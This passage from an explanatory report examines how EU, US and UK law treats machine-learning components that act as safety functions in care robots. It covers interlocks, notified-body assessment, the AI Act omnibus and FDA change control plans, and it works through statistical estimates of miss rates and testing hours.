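The cuff detector could be an assistance system of this kind. It would slow or stop the arm when a cuff seemed to have caught, while a separate interlock still cut the power at the illustrative limit of 30 newtons. The detector would be unable to raise that limit or keep the power on. If it missed a snag, the person would have the same protection as if the robot had no detector.

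A learned component becomes a safety function once the robot takes more risk because of its output, even if it is listed in the manual as a convenience feature. Suppose a 150-kilogram fetching robot normally drives at 0.3 metres per second but speeds up to 1 metre per second when a camera network detects nobody in the room. If the network misses someone, the robot could hit them with about 11 times the kinetic energy it has at its normal speed.

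The designers could let the robot speed up only when both the network and a conventional laser scanner detect no one. If the scanner misses one person in 10,000, the network misses one in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss one person in 10 million. But their misses may not be independent, because someone lying under a blanket may be hard for both to detect. If the network also misses a tenth of the people the scanner misses, both miss one person in 100,000, which is 100 times as many.

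A second channel also helps find faults, as it does in the force interlock. The fetching robot could stay slow whenever the scanner and the network gave different results. It could also look for a test object on its charging dock every morning and stay slow all day if the network failed to detect it. This test would reveal a dirty lens, but not a network that recognises the test object and misses people in wheelchairs.

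A monitor can also collect the evidence that testing requires. When the 30-newton interlock acts without a warning from the cuff detector, the robot records a probable miss, and the interlock still protects the person. Ten thousand robots that each dress people for an hour a day would accumulate three million hours in 300 days. The manufacturer could then ask to have the detector accepted as a safety function, provided nobody had retrained it in the meantime.

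### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its rules for a learned component depend on whether the component performs a safety function. The table applies these rules to a care robot that counts as machinery.

| Component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned policy that dresses a person but performs no safety function | The manufacturer |
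| Fixed interlock that the manufacturer builds into its own robot | The manufacturer |
| Fixed safety controller sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the requirements; otherwise an outside body |
| "Self-evolving" learned component that performs a safety function | Always an outside body |

The outside body, called a notified body, can examine a sample of the design, assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. If the learned component is part of a larger machine, the requirement covers only the system that performs the safety function. In the law's recitals, which explain its reasons, the European Union justifies the requirement by citing such systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A manufacturer that buys a certified learned component does not need a second certificate just for building it into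 a robot.

These rules give manufacturers a good reason to put a learned policy behind a fixed interlock, because they can then assess the robot themselves. But then nobody outside the company has to check the policy, even though it controls every movement of the sleeve.

The regulation also limits what a machine may learn after it is sold. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A dressing robot could therefore learn that one person likes the left sleeve first, but could not raise its own force limit after encountering several tight jackets. Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine.

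The manufacturer must make it possible to record how software-based safety systems reach their decisions and keep the data for a year. After an accident, an investigator could use the data to see whether the detector or the interlock had failed. However, the record exists only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so the rule does not give an injured person or their family a right to see it.

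Planned updates belong in the original risk assessment. Anyone who makes an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk must carry out a new conformity assessment if the machine then needs significant new protection. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its robot every month should therefore describe those changes and their risks before the first sale.

The regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules cover them, and its recitals give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A manufacturer might argue that a laundry-folding humanoid is an appliance too. The argument seems weak for a robot that dresses or lifts people, but a general-purpose humanoid could start out doing laundry and later learn to dress people.

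### What counts as "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Most networks in robots would then not need the outside assessment, because their settings are fixed before the robots leave the factory.

Intertek (2025) expects a broader reading that also covers networks frozen after training. Intertek sells certification and would gain from this reading, but the recitals give the reading some support. They exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen cuff detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, so it may not meet the second condition. The broader reading also fits the rule's purpose, since a frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning.

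Official guidance on AI-supported safety functions may arrive late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the European Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide, on subjects such as cyber security and vibration. The editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding. A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot with a learned safety function in January would be wise to book a notified body.

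### The link with the AI Act

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems originally applied directly to machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed this in July 2026. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists only two earlier changes to the Machinery Regulation, a correction of dates and a set of emergency procedures.

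From January 2027, notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions for just over 18 months before the new AI requirements exist. The general safety requirements still apply in full (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

Industry wanted to avoid meeting two sets of rules. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, objected in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) to the costly double assessment of industrial robots and other products. During the negotiations, VDMA, which represents machine builders, preferred the original rules to a halfway solution, which it feared would add to the confusion. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* called the removal of machinery from the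 AI Act's direct rules "concerning", because workers could be seriously injured or killed if a safety-critical AI system failed.

Whether the change weakens protection depends on requirements the Commission has not yet written. The law requires the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so the immediate problem is delay. But even under the original timetable, the high-risk rules for machinery would not have applied until August 2027.

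### Care robots that are medical devices

The omnibus removed only machinery from the AI Act's direct application, so the Act still applies directly to medical devices, including most transfer robots and many exoskeletons. Its high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to devices that need assessment by an outside body. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers do not have to meet the same requirement twice.

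Ordinary patient hoists are in the lowest EU risk class for medical devices, where manufacturers mostly assess their own products. If a transfer robot were in the same class, that condition might exempt its learned safety function from the high-risk rules, even though a similar function in a non-medical care robot would need assessment by a notified body. However, a regulator might well place a robot that carries people by itself in a higher class.

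Models on sale before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. This spares manufacturers from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. If retraining a fall detector on frailer users counted as a significant change, a manufacturer might prefer to keep selling the old version.

The United States has a way to approve such changes in advance. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

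For example, an exoskeleton might use a network to detect when its wearer is about to stumble. The plan could allow retraining on recordings from more wearers if the new network detects all of 300 recorded stumbles not used in its training and performs no worse for any group of users. Adding stair climbing would probably require a new submission.

This is a sensible way to avoid both excessive paperwork and unreviewed updates, but it does not strengthen the evidence. If the network detects all 300 stumbles, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 100. For a wearer who stumbles once a day, it could still miss a stumble every few months.

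### Home robots in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, a home robot that is not a medical device falls mainly under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). CPSC does not approve products before they go on sale, but manufacturers must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. UL 3300, a safety standard for service robots, is voluntary. A company could apparently sell a home robot with a learned safety function without any outside assessment, though fear of lawsuits may lead it to get one.

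The United Kingdom has different machinery rules for Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Great Britain's date from 2008 and follow the EU directive that the Machinery Regulation replaces. Its general rules on consumer product safety date from 2005. Neither set was written with machine learning in mind, but a 2025 Act gives ministers the power to update them. In Northern Ireland, EU machinery law applies under the Windsor Framework, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the omnibus links the new regulation to that agreement. The same robot could therefore need assessment by a notified body in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

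Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* (July 2025) presents the findings of *Automating the Home*, a report that Massimiliano Zecca of Loughborough co-led for the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. The report found no clear UK framework for care robots in people's homes. Its nine recommendations include safety standards based on ISO 13482 but enforced through national law, regular testing in varied homes, a national system for tracking safety problems, and a dedicated regulator.

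The report is about socially assistive robots. The university's examples are ElliQ, which talks to older people and gives them reminders, and smart speakers such as Alexa. These can't pull a sleeve or block a door. Making ISO 13482 law would help with robots that can, but the standard has only about a page on autonomous decisions, so it would not settle whether a learned component may be the safety function. Regular testing and a national record of failures would help more, because they could reveal when an update had made a robot worse.

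### Should learned parts stay out of safety functions?

The argument against using learned components as safety functions is that nobody can adequately assess the risk. KAN (2021), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, argued that manufacturers must be able to judge the risks of their products, and that the designers of complex learned systems often cannot satisfactorily explain a system's behaviour even afterwards. Juncker, a French lawyer who co-wrote a history of the regulation, notes that experts had described the limits of machine learning in safety uses long before the EU began to revise its machinery law in 2016. Research on explaining neural networks has advanced since 2021, but a limit that engineers can check beforehand is still much better than an explanation after an accident.

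The argument for allowing learned components in the safety function is that conventional sensors cannot recognise people well enough. A laser scanner that sweeps the room at shin height detects obstacles, but it cannot distinguish a resident's legs from a chair's, and it may miss someone lying below the beam. A force sensor detects a person only after contact, so without learned sensing, people would have no protection from some hazards until the robot touched them. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt self-evolving machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", which would probably be hard without learned perception.

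Suppose that a fleet's robots drive towards a fallen person lying below the scanner's beam 50 times a year. A camera network that misses one such person in 100 would cut collisions from 50 a year to one every two years. About 300 staged trials without a miss would support that miss rate. The network alone would fall far short of performance level d, but leaving it out would be a serious mistake. The sceptics' objection is much stronger if the manufacturer uses the network to justify removing the bumper or raising the speed.

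In the harder cases, no conventional sensor can replace the learned component. For example, only a learned classifier is likely to recognise that a resident has regained their balance and no longer needs holding. Designers can still reduce the harm that a mistake would cause. If a missed detection leads to a gentle bump instead of a broken hip, the risk graph in ISO 13482 may require only level a or b. Showing that the failure rate is within the limit for level b takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, which 1,000 robots running day and night would complete in 12.5 days. Testing can therefore justify a learned safety function when a failure would cause little harm, but the manufacturer would have to repeat the test after retraining.

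A component that recognises when the robot is confining somebody would probably not be a safety function under the Machinery Regulation if it only protects a resident's freedom to leave the room, because the Regulation defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health. A manufacturer could then fit the component without anyone outside the company having to check whether it works.
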